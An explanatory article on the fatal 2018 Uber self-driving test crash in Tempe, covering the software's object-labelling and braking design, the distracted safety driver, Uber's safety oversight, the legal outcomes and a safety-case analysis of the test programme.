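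The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop. Its radar first picked her up about 107 metres ahead, almost four times the 28 metres the car would have needed to stop if braking at a steady 7 metres per second squared.

The cameras' contribution is less clear. The NTSB's timeline attributes every label to the radar or the lidar, although the system combined data from all three kinds of sensor. In the forward camera's recording, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see considerably further than a similar recording from a separate dashboard camera suggests.

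### A new label meant a new object

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on its label and location. For example, it generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal, treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

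Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the record of that object's past movement. It changed Herzberg's label five times at the moments listed in the table, and several more times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. The NTSB does not explain why, although a person pushing a bicycle has some features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist.

This erased the best evidence that she was crossing. *Death By Uber Part 2*, Green's critique of the police investigation, gives her walking speed as 6.32 feet (1.93 metres) per second. At that speed, she would have moved about 5 metres sideways between the lidar's first detection and 2.5 seconds before impact. A vehicle or bicycle travelling along its lane doesn't move sideways that far. But the software had labelled her a bicycle only a tenth of a second earlier, and she had moved about 19 centimetres since then. It predicted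 that the bicycle would continue along the left lane.

The software also did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted that Herzberg would cross, using her measured speed and direction, if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian. It never did, so the missing goal probably mattered less than the lost history. The NTSB's account is not completely clear here, because according to one passage the software failed to label her a pedestrian *because* she was away from a crosswalk. If so, her location affected the label as well as the prediction.

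A wrong prediction made the software's response dangerous 1.5 seconds before impact. Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer to the right of her. That would have been reasonable for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right, so the plan directed the car towards the space she was about to enter.

Three-tenths of a second later, the software again classified her as a bicycle and placed her fully in the car's path. By then the car could no longer steer around her. The software still seems to have treated her as a bicycle riding along the car's lane, not a person crossing it, and it detected the danger because she was already in the way.

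### The one-second hold on braking

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or by changing its braking at a rate (called jerk) above 5 metres per second cubed. At Uber's jerk limit, the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 metres per second squared.

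When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a step called action suppression. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver had a chance to take over. The software did not alert the driver when the hold began.

If the hazard was still there after the hold, the software calculated whether the car could avoid a collision within the two limits. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

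These rules worked badly together. An emergency was, by definition, too severe for the permitted braking, and at 43 mph the car travelled about 19 metres during the one-second hold. Unless the hazard moved away, turned out to be false or left room to steer around it, the gentle braking permitted after the hold would be even less adequate. Uber was therefore relying almost entirely on the safety driver in a real emergency that persisted.

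Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which could make a car brake unnecessarily or swerve violently. This was a legitimate concern. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

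The NTSB accepts that a brief hold may be reasonable in a system still under development, but concludes that refusing to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous. Uber's concern about false alarms is also a weaker reason for refusing to brake hard than for the hold. By the end of the hold, the software had checked the hazard for a second and still detected it, so a false alarm was less likely than at the start. The concern also doesn't explain why the alert came so late, because a sound at the start of the hold could not by itself have caused a rear-end crash. However, with 1.2 seconds left, an earlier alert might not have saved Herzberg.

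### How much braking would have helped

How much difference would immediate braking have made? The estimates here are not the NTSB's, but they use its recorded speeds. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, when the software recognised the emergency. Averaging the speeds between the recorded times puts it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. With constant braking $a$ over a distance $d$, a car that starts at speed $v_0$ slows to

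$$v=\sqrt{v_0^2-2ad}$$

At Uber's maximum braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, this gives 7.8 metres a second, or between 17 and 18 mph. Police tests found that the car could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, enough to stop it in 20.7 metres.

If the braking has to build up gradually at a jerk of $j$, the speed and distance after $t$ seconds are

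$$v=v_0-\tfrac{1}{2}jt^2,\qquad d=v_0t-\tfrac{1}{6}jt^3$$

With Uber's jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the car covers the 22.3 metres in 1.23 seconds and is still travelling at about 35 mph at the end.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| Immediate 0.92 g | Stops about 1.6 metres short |
| Immediate 7 m/s² | 17 to 18 mph |
| Building to 7 m/s² at 20 m/s³, Uber's later jerk limit | About 23 mph |
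| Building at 5 m/s³, Uber's jerk limit at the time | About 35 mph |
| Actual crash | 39 mph |

Removing the hold alone would have made only a modest difference, because the jerk limit would still have kept the braking weak. The 35 mph estimate assumes that braking started from zero. The car was already slowing for its turn, and including that deceleration lowers the estimate to about 30 mph.

The first two results assume that the brakes reach full force instantly, which no real brakes do. A delay of less than a tenth of a second would use up the 1.6-metre margin. With a half-second delay, as in the example in the first section, a car braking at 0.92 g would still hit at about 27 mph.

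Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies driverless cars, calculated an impact speed of 15 mph for Jalopnik's *Why Volvo's Auto-Braking System Might Have Kept The Self-Driving Uber Crash*. He used the preliminary figures, which put the car about 25 metres away and set the threshold for emergency braking at 6.5 metres per second squared. The formula above gives the same speed with those figures. The estimate here is higher because the NTSB later revised them.

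Todd Humphreys estimated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph in the last 1.3 seconds, according to the UT Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*. This matches braking at 6.5 metres per second squared for 1.3 seconds. But braking would have delayed the car's arrival at Herzberg, giving it more time to slow down. If the brakes worked instantly, the car would therefore have reached her at less than 24 mph.

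Immediate braking could also have given the pedestrian time to get out of the way. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached the point of impact about 0.4 seconds later than it did. At the walking speed Green gives, she would have moved another 0.8 metres to the right in that time. The damage was slightly to the right of the middle of the car's front, so this might have been enough for the car to miss her.

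Even a slower impact would have improved Herzberg's chances of survival. A pedestrian hit at 40 mph has about a 45% chance of dying, compared with 4% at 15 mph, according to a 2011 AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study cited by Jalopnik. These figures are averages and don't establish whether she would have survived.

A better prediction would have helped more than harder braking. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on braking and jerk. It could therefore have stopped in time if the software had correctly predicted then that the pedestrian would cross and had braked at once.

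### Volvo's emergency brake

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, a Volvo system that includes automatic emergency braking and can detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to set this up.

The two companies gave two technical reasons for switching off Volvo's City Safety system. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, so each might misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize between the two systems if both sent braking commands at once. These were real problems, but switching off City Safety removed an independent safeguard that Uber's software did not fully replace. For example, Uber's software would not brake to make a collision less severe, as City Safety would.

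After the crash, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded. Engineers ran 20 variations with different walking speeds and crossing angles for Herzberg, and assumed that the driver did nothing. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the car avoided the collision because slowing down gave her time to get past it. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

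The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the modelled system recognised that the pedestrian was on a collision course as soon as she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's view, 50 metres away. Uber's system failed at this kind of recognition. The result therefore shows what the brakes could have done if the sensors and software had recognised the danger in time, not that City Safety had an 85% chance of preventing the crash.

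It is also unclear how the simulation dealt with City Safety's stated limits. Jalopnik reports that the system does not warn or brake for pedestrians above 43 mph, and argues that the Uber car was within that limit, but this argument relies on the preliminary speed of 43 mph at first detection. In the final data, the car was travelling at 44.6 mph when the simulated warning sounded and about 43.6 mph when the simulated braking began.

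Physical tests provide some support. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars for insurers, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 at the correct speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reported that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. *Fatal Uber self-driving crash would have been avoided* (2018) adds that Thatcham tested the system in the dark. In tests by Euro NCAP, a European car-safety programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, but the Uber car was going faster.

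Experts differed on how much Volvo's system would have helped. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said it would have "prevented or mitigated" the crash, but he told Claims Journal (2018) only that Herzberg might have survived. Jake Fisher of Consumer Reports told Jalopnik that a system like this would not necessarily have stopped the car in time at that speed, but would have made the crash less severe. Fisher's view fits the evidence best, because the car did not always avoid the dummy in the tests.

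### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had changed most of the design choices that contributed to Herzberg's death.

| Situation | System in the crash | System from December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| An object's label changes | Ignores its earlier positions | Uses its earlier positions |
| A pedestrian is away from a crosswalk | Assigns no crossing goal | Can assign a crossing goal |
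| The software recognises an emergency | Holds back braking for one second | Can brake immediately |
| Braking cannot prevent the collision | Sounds an alert and slows gently | Brakes hard to reduce the impact |
| Braking has to build up | Limits jerk to 5 m/s³ | Limits jerk to 20 m/s³ |
| Uber's system is in control | Switches off Volvo's emergency braking | Leaves Volvo's emergency braking on |

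Uber solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. Both companies had considered the systems incompatible, but got them working together in only nine months. The conflict was therefore a reason to do more engineering before testing on public roads, and did not require the car to drive without the second system.

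Uber also reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms after it removed the hold. This suggests that its original fear may have been exaggerated, but the evidence is limited because Uber was by then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, and had made other changes to the software at the same time. False alarms might be more common at 45 mph, where the system has to react to objects much further away.

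At the NTSB's request, Uber tested the changes by running the sensor data recorded in the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross. The car would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, and Uber concluded that it would have avoided the crash. This is plausible, because stopping in the remaining distance would have required average braking of less than 3 metres per second squared, well within even the old limits.

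However, Uber ran the simulation itself, using a crash that its engineers had already studied for months, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would have handled a different pedestrian. It also can't show which change made the difference. The new version included improvements beyond those in the table, some of which Uber had planned before the crash, and it labelled Herzberg correctly from the start. With a correct and stable label, the software would have kept her tracking history even under the old rule.

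## The 2018 Uber crash: the safety driver and the company

Uber's software relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene in an emergency. She was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the car hit Elaine Herzberg. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but also found that Uber had removed or neglected several safeguards that might have kept her watching the road.

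### What the camera and phone records show

The NTSB used video from a camera Uber had installed facing the driver's seat to measure how long Vasquez looked down. The car was moving for 31.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads. She spent 34% of the moving time, almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. At the 45 mph speed limit there, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time.

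The safety driver looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. Seven of the glances lasted at least three seconds. The last one began just before the radar first detected Herzberg and continued through nearly all of the software's wrong labels and predictions.

The video shows Vasquez taking a phone from a backpack before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. Streaming records show that her account played a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. Police said she had been watching *The Voice*, according to Fortune (2019). The evidence that she was watching is strong but indirect, because the camera didn't record the phone's screen.

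Vasquez gave NTSB investigators a different account. She said her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the car's tablet, on which drivers noted unusual events. But the tablet recorded no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash. In 2023, her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee, while the programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). If that is true, work distracted her, which would make Uber more responsible. But it contradicts what she first said about both phones, and by either account she was not watching the road.

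### How long an attentive driver would have had

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, depending on when the driver saw her. The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still in a bend, where drivers mostly watch their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres away, just after Herzberg entered the lane to its left.

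The NTSB seems to have shortened each of these times by the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. This is too strict, because a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. The car needed about 22 metres to stop, so the driver could have waited about 2.6 seconds after the bend, or 4.2 seconds after the first detection, before braking hard. Any delay in the brakes would shorten both times.

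The street lighting was good enough for a driver to see Herzberg. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car saw a colleague with a bicycle, in similar dark clothes, from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so that distance is a best case, but it is almost twice the distance at which the radar first detected Herzberg.

### Automation complacency

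The NTSB calls Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", in which people monitor a machine less closely because it rarely fails. It cites research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995. The ship's satellite receiver had lost its signal and was estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. The crew trusted the display for more than a day, until the ship ran aground about 17 miles off course.

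The NTSB cites a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Volunteers at a simplified flight simulator did three jobs at once. They kept a marker on target by hand, managed fuel levels, and supervised an automatic system that was supposed to correct faults on a set of gauges. For some volunteers, the system always corrected the same number of faults, either 14 or 9 out of every 16, and for others it alternated between the two. People with the consistent system noticed only about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for people whose system varied. People monitored the gauges well when that was their only job.

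These results suggest that people neglect an automated task when it seems predictable and something else needs their attention. The comparison with Vasquez is imperfect because the researchers assigned the other tasks, while she apparently chose hers. Even the better system missed one fault in eight, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures.

A 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. People searched for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner, which is usually the right decision but occasionally makes them miss something important.

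In a field study published in 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the IIHS followed 20 drivers for four weeks. Those whose cars kept themselves centred in the lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start, for example by using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, but the pattern fits the Uber safety driver, who had been working alone for almost five months.

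A safety driver who is watching the road may still fail to act. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues reported experiments on a test track with cars that drove themselves very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it, although they had been told about the system's limits. The researchers concluded that drivers also have to understand that they need to act. Unlike someone driving an ordinary car, a safety driver may wait to see whether the car will brake by itself. Most drivers in the experiments did respond in time, so the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have avoided or softened the crash is still reasonable.

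### Failures that come with a warning

*At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Uber's cars failed more often and more dramatically than competitors' cars. The New York Times reported in the same month that Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, or roughly one intervention per lap of the test route. Such frequent interventions seem hard to reconcile with complacency.

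One possible explanation is that many interventions were minor, or that the car prompted them. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A driver who gets a warning before most failures can look away without consequences until a failure comes with no warning or, as in Herzberg's case, with one too late to help.

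Suppose a test car makes a dangerous mistake without warning once every 100 hours, and its driver looks away a third of the time. On average, the driver will miss one mistake every 300 hours, or 60 five-hour shifts. Until then, looking away will seem harmless. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable, looking away will seem harmless for ten times as long.

A company gains this experience much faster than any one driver does. Uber had 40 test cars in Tempe. If each drove ten hours a day with a driver like this, the fleet would make more than one mistake a day while the driver wasn't watching. The company could therefore use its records to learn about a danger that most of its drivers had never encountered.

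### How Uber weakened its own checks

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, and the other used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and note unusual events. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person, after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. The company told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars. Vasquez had started training in the second seat and switched to the single-driver role on 25 October.

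The tablet simplified note-taking, but the driver now had to look away from the road to enter the notes. Uber also no longer had a second person in the car to watch the road and remind the driver of her duties. Vasquez probably would not have streamed television for 40 minutes next to a colleague.

The inward camera could have replaced some of this supervision, but managers seldom watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle, but the company dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. Managers checked so rarely that they probably missed other cases.

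Nobody had reported Vasquez, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her videos before the crash. She received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 drivers, so each supervisor could have watched ten minutes of video per driver every week in less than three hours. If Vasquez behaved on other shifts as she did on the night of the crash, ten minutes would almost certainly have been enough for a supervisor to notice her behaviour.

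Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience managing it. The division required drug tests before hiring and after a crash, but Vasquez never took one, even though her supervisor came to the scene. A police specialist examined her there and found no reason to test her, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor in the crash. Still, the missed tests suggest that Uber's poor enforcement went beyond its phone rule.

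### Robbie Miller's warning

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed the division's head, other executives and company lawyers. He wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", usually because the driver or the technology had behaved poorly (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He added that several drivers did not appear to have been properly vetted or trained, and that repeated violations rarely led to dismissal.

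SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) reports that Miller also objected that Uber's cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) says he proposed putting a second person back in each car. He left the company that month. The news site The Information published the email in December 2018, after checking his claims with current and former employees.

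Miller's figure implies about 14 cases of damage in February. The records Uber gave the NTSB show an average of only about two crashes and incidents a month while cars were driving themselves. Miller may also have counted damage that occurred while people were driving, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

Uber could not have hired and trained new staff in five days, since training took at least three weeks. But it had 254 drivers for 40 cars, so it could probably have paired them up immediately by running fewer cars or shorter hours. Uber later said that its internal safety review had included the information in the email.

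### The reorganisation

After the crash, Uber commissioned an outside review and carried out its own. The table shows the main changes the company had made to staffing and management by the time the NTSB reported in November 2019.

| Area | In March 2018 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of old video | A chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to the supervisor |
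| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Phone policy | Part of a larger booklet | A separate document that each driver signs |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | A safety department independent of development and testing |
| Safety concerns | Drivers encouraged to report violations | Any employee can ask for testing to stop |

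The chime might have prevented the crash. With a three-second delay, it would have sounded about seven times in the last three minutes of the drive, and Vasquez might have put the phone away. If she hadn't, the last chime would have come about three seconds before impact. To stop in time, she would have had to look up, understand the situation and brake hard in just under two seconds. This is possible but difficult, and the test-track experiment suggests that some drivers would still have waited too long.

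Uber also began building a safety management system, a formal process for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. It expected to finish by 2024, but sold its self-driving division to Aurora, a self-driving company, in January 2021.

### The criminal cases

KQED reports that Yavapai County decided whether to charge Uber because neighbouring Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a potential conflict of interest. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. According to Quartz's *Uber found not criminally liable in last year’s self-driving car death*, she also doubted that the collision video accurately showed what had happened. She asked the police to investigate Vasquez further.

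Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes the probation, the court can reclassify the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Because she pleaded guilty, her lawyers' account of the two phones was never tested at trial.

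### Who was responsible?

The NTSB's rules prevent it from assigning blame, but it distinguishes between probable and contributing causes. It concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

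The road's design may have encouraged Herzberg to cross there. The median had brickwork that looked like a path, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet (116 metres) away. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. The NTSB describes this change but does not list the road's design as a cause.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the findings but added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable". He thought both the driver and the company had become complacent. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times, and Uber had removed the second person from the car because testing seemed to be going well. He criticised Uber for having cameras but not using them to check whether drivers followed the phone rule. He also argued that Herzberg bore some responsibility for her own safety.

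An analysis on the website Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicts itself by emphasising how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car, yet concluding that Vasquez caused the crash. The day after the board adopted the report, the NTSB's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that drivers "do not perform well on tasks requiring passive vigilance". He was discussing driver-assistance systems, but the same problem affects test vehicles. The two findings are still partly compatible, because people can be poor at a task in general while one of them also makes a choice that guarantees failure. Streaming television is a more deliberate lapse than letting one's mind wander.

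The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a broader version of the objection. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often absorbs the blame, even if they had little control, and this protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control.

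Parts of the Tempe case fit this description. Uber, not Vasquez, decided to remove the second person, hold back the brakes without alerting the driver, and leave the videos unwatched. Vasquez has a criminal conviction, while Uber faced no charges.

The main reply is that Vasquez broke a clear rule, the phone ban that Uber taught drivers in their first week of training. She had little control over Uber's software, but she could largely control where she looked. The Air France pilots were trying to understand a failing system, whereas Vasquez had stopped watching long before anything went wrong.

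This reply is a good reason to hold Vasquez responsible, but it doesn't excuse Uber. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash, but a second person in the car or a supervisor who had checked her videos might have prevented it too. Uber's case is weakest because it had already caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, yet kept relying on a driver working alone to follow it.

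## The Uber test programme examined as a safety case

When Uber put its test cars on the roads of Tempe with one person on board, it had no formal safety plan explaining why this was safe enough. A safety case gives that explanation. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) defines it as a valid and understandable argument, with convincing evidence, that a system meets its safety goals in a particular environment. Unlike a case study, which looks back at an event to learn from it, a safety case should come before a company exposes the public to the risk.

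British rules on major hazards in the chemical industry introduced the safety case in the 1980s, according to *The Open Safety Case Framework*, the journal version of the same paper. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly and others developed at the University of York in the 1990s. A rectangle holds a claim, and arrows lead from it to the narrower claims that support it. A parallelogram shows how the broad claim divides into narrower ones. Each branch should end in a circle, which stands for evidence such as a test report. Ovals hold assumptions, and a diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

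For example, the claim that a car travelling at 15 metres a second can stop for a pedestrian 45 metres ahead might rest on brake tests in which it stopped within 26 metres. The argument assumes the road is as dry as it was in the tests. On ice, the test results would still be correct, but they would no longer support the claim.

### The argument behind Uber's tests

No public document contains an argument of this kind from Uber about its tests in Tempe, so the table reconstructs one from the design of Uber's software and its rules for drivers. The top claim would have been that the cars were acceptably safe on mapped roads in Tempe, by day and night, at up to 45 mph, with one safety driver.

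| Supporting claim | Evidence Uber could have offered | What the crash investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects road users and predicts their paths | About 50,000 laps of the test route | The system detected Herzberg but never predicted that she would cross |
| If the system fails, either it brakes or the driver does | Driver training in emergency situations | The system held back its brakes, and the driver braked after the impact |
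| The driver is attentive | A phone ban and a required posture | The driver looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving |
| Uber would notice an inattentive driver | Inward-facing cameras and 18 detected phone violations | There was no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos |

The 50,000 laps, about 560,000 miles in total, are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if no one had died during them, the formula in the section on software failures would give an upper limit of 5.4 fatal crashes per million miles, more than 200 times the human rate in the insurers' study. The laps also tested the software and the drivers together, because drivers could step in when the software made a mistake.

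Uber also had reason to doubt an assumption behind the first claim. Its software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing when they were away from a crosswalk, yet its training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for people who cross elsewhere. Drivers told the NTSB that they met such people on the road, "routinely" according to one passage of the NTSB's report and "occasionally" according to another. A written safety case might have exposed the mismatch between Uber's training and its software, because someone would have had to list the hazards in one place.

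The second claim depended on the driver braking, because of the one-second hold and the gentle braking after it, even though it appears to offer two chances of braking. It was therefore true only if the driver was attentive.

Uber supported that third claim mostly with rules. Drivers had to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, which Uber said would promote vigilance. Such rules are not evidence of what drivers actually do.

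As for the fourth claim, Uber told investigators that managers checked videos at random, but it could not document how often because it kept records only when they found a violation. The 18 phone violations are therefore hard to interpret, since they would mean that 90% of drivers broke the rule if managers had checked 20 drivers, but only 9% if they had checked 200. Without knowing how many drivers had been checked, Uber could not use the violations as evidence that its supervision worked.

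### One driver counted three times

Three of Uber's decisions depended on an attentive driver. Uber let the software hold back the brakes and did without Volvo's emergency braking because the driver would take over. It also let the driver work alone because the new tablet supposedly left enough attention for the road. Each decision might have seemed reasonable by itself, but anyone who approved them separately would have relied on the same driver's attention three times.

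Suppose a driver fails to respond to one emergency in ten. A reviewer who thought that the car had three independent backups, each with this failure rate, would calculate the chance that all three fail as

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1=0.001$$

or one emergency in a thousand. But if all three backups are the same driver, they fail together, and the true figure is one in ten. The reviewer would have underestimated the danger by a factor of 100.

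A separate emergency brake would be a real second safeguard, though even then the failure rates may not multiply. For two safeguards $A$ and $B$, the correct formula is

$$P(A\text{ and }B\text{ fail})=P(A\text{ fails})\times P(B\text{ fails}\mid A\text{ fails})$$

The last term is the chance that $B$ fails when $A$ has failed. It equals $B$'s ordinary failure rate only if the two failures are independent. Darkness, for example, can make them dependent, because it makes a pedestrian harder for both a driver and a camera to see. The table gives invented failure rates for a driver and an emergency brake, with half of all emergencies at night.

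| Conditions | Driver fails | Brake fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 4% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Night | 16% | 35% | 5.6% |
| Average | 10% | 20% | 2.9% |

Multiplying the two average failure rates gives 2%, but both safeguards fail in 2.9% of emergencies because both are less reliable in the dark. The extra brake is still well worth having, because without it the car would rely on a driver who fails 10% of the time. This shared weakness makes the two safeguards somewhat less useful together, whereas Uber's three decisions left only one safeguard.

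The remedy is to write down what each safeguard depends on. In an online discussion among safety engineers, Jackson (2019) argued that designers of any system that interacts with the physical world must state their assumptions and assess the risk that each is wrong. If Uber had listed its assumptions this way, "the driver is attentive" would have appeared three times, which would have been an obvious warning.

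### When an attacker chooses the moment

There was no attacker in Tempe, but a safety case for a robotaxi has to consider one. Random failures occur in all kinds of conditions, so their danger is an average over conditions $c$, weighted by how common each one is:

$$P_{\text{random}}=\sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{all safeguards fail}\mid c)$$

An attacker can wait for the worst conditions, so the relevant figure is closer to

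$$P_{\text{attack}}=\max_c P(\text{all safeguards fail}\mid c)$$

In the emergency-brake example, this raises the figure from 2.9% to 5.6%, because the attacker would strike at night. The maximum covers only conditions that the attacker can recognise or create. FusionRipper, the attack on satellite positioning, is a practical example, since the attacker waits until the vehicle's software relies too heavily on the satellites.

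An attacker can also control how often emergencies happen. If a sensor fault hides a pedestrian once in a million miles, the safeguards are rarely needed. But an attacker with a laser beside the road may be able to hide a pedestrian from every passing car, so the safeguards have to work every time. Ordinary driving can't show how well they would do this, however many miles the fleet covers, because the fleet may never have been attacked.

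Evidence that a system can resist attackers also goes out of date faster than evidence about random faults. A brake part that fails once in a million hours this year will probably fail about as often next year, but attackers can find new methods. For example, randomised pulse timing made it much harder to add chosen shapes to lidar data, but researchers then found a way to hide objects without predicting the pulses.

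A safety case therefore needs claims about attacks that don't depend on how many people try. One such claim is that an intruder on a traffic network can't change which green signals a conflict monitor allows without opening the cabinet. This assumes that the cabinet is secure, which needs its own evidence. Other useful evidence includes attempts by skilled outsiders to break into the system and records of how quickly the company detects and repairs flaws.

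### The engineering standards

Four standards cover different parts of the problem.

| Standard | First published | Subject | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011 | Faults in electronics and software | Rates hazards and sets stricter requirements for the worst |
| ISO 21448 | 2019, in a preliminary form | Limits of a design that works as built | Searches for known and unknown dangerous situations |
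| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Attacks | Rates threats by their possible harm and how feasible they are |
| UL 4600 | 2020 | The whole safety argument | Lists what a safety case must consider |

Only ISO 26262 existed at the time of the crash, and it covers production vehicles, not prototypes. Its method might not have exposed Uber's mistake either. It rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver or someone else could avoid the harm. An engineer who assumed an attentive safety driver could rate a braking fault as easy to control, which would weaken yet another safeguard by lowering the requirements for the brakes.

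ISO/SAE 21434 accounts for the attacker's freedom to choose by letting engineers rate how feasible an attack is without estimating how often someone will try it. The rating is based on the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity the attack requires.

According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for automation at levels 3 to 5. UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 are meant to close the gap. In a presentation for Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, Lieu (2021) gave a similar reason for using safety cases: no single test or standard can cover the safety of an automated vehicle.

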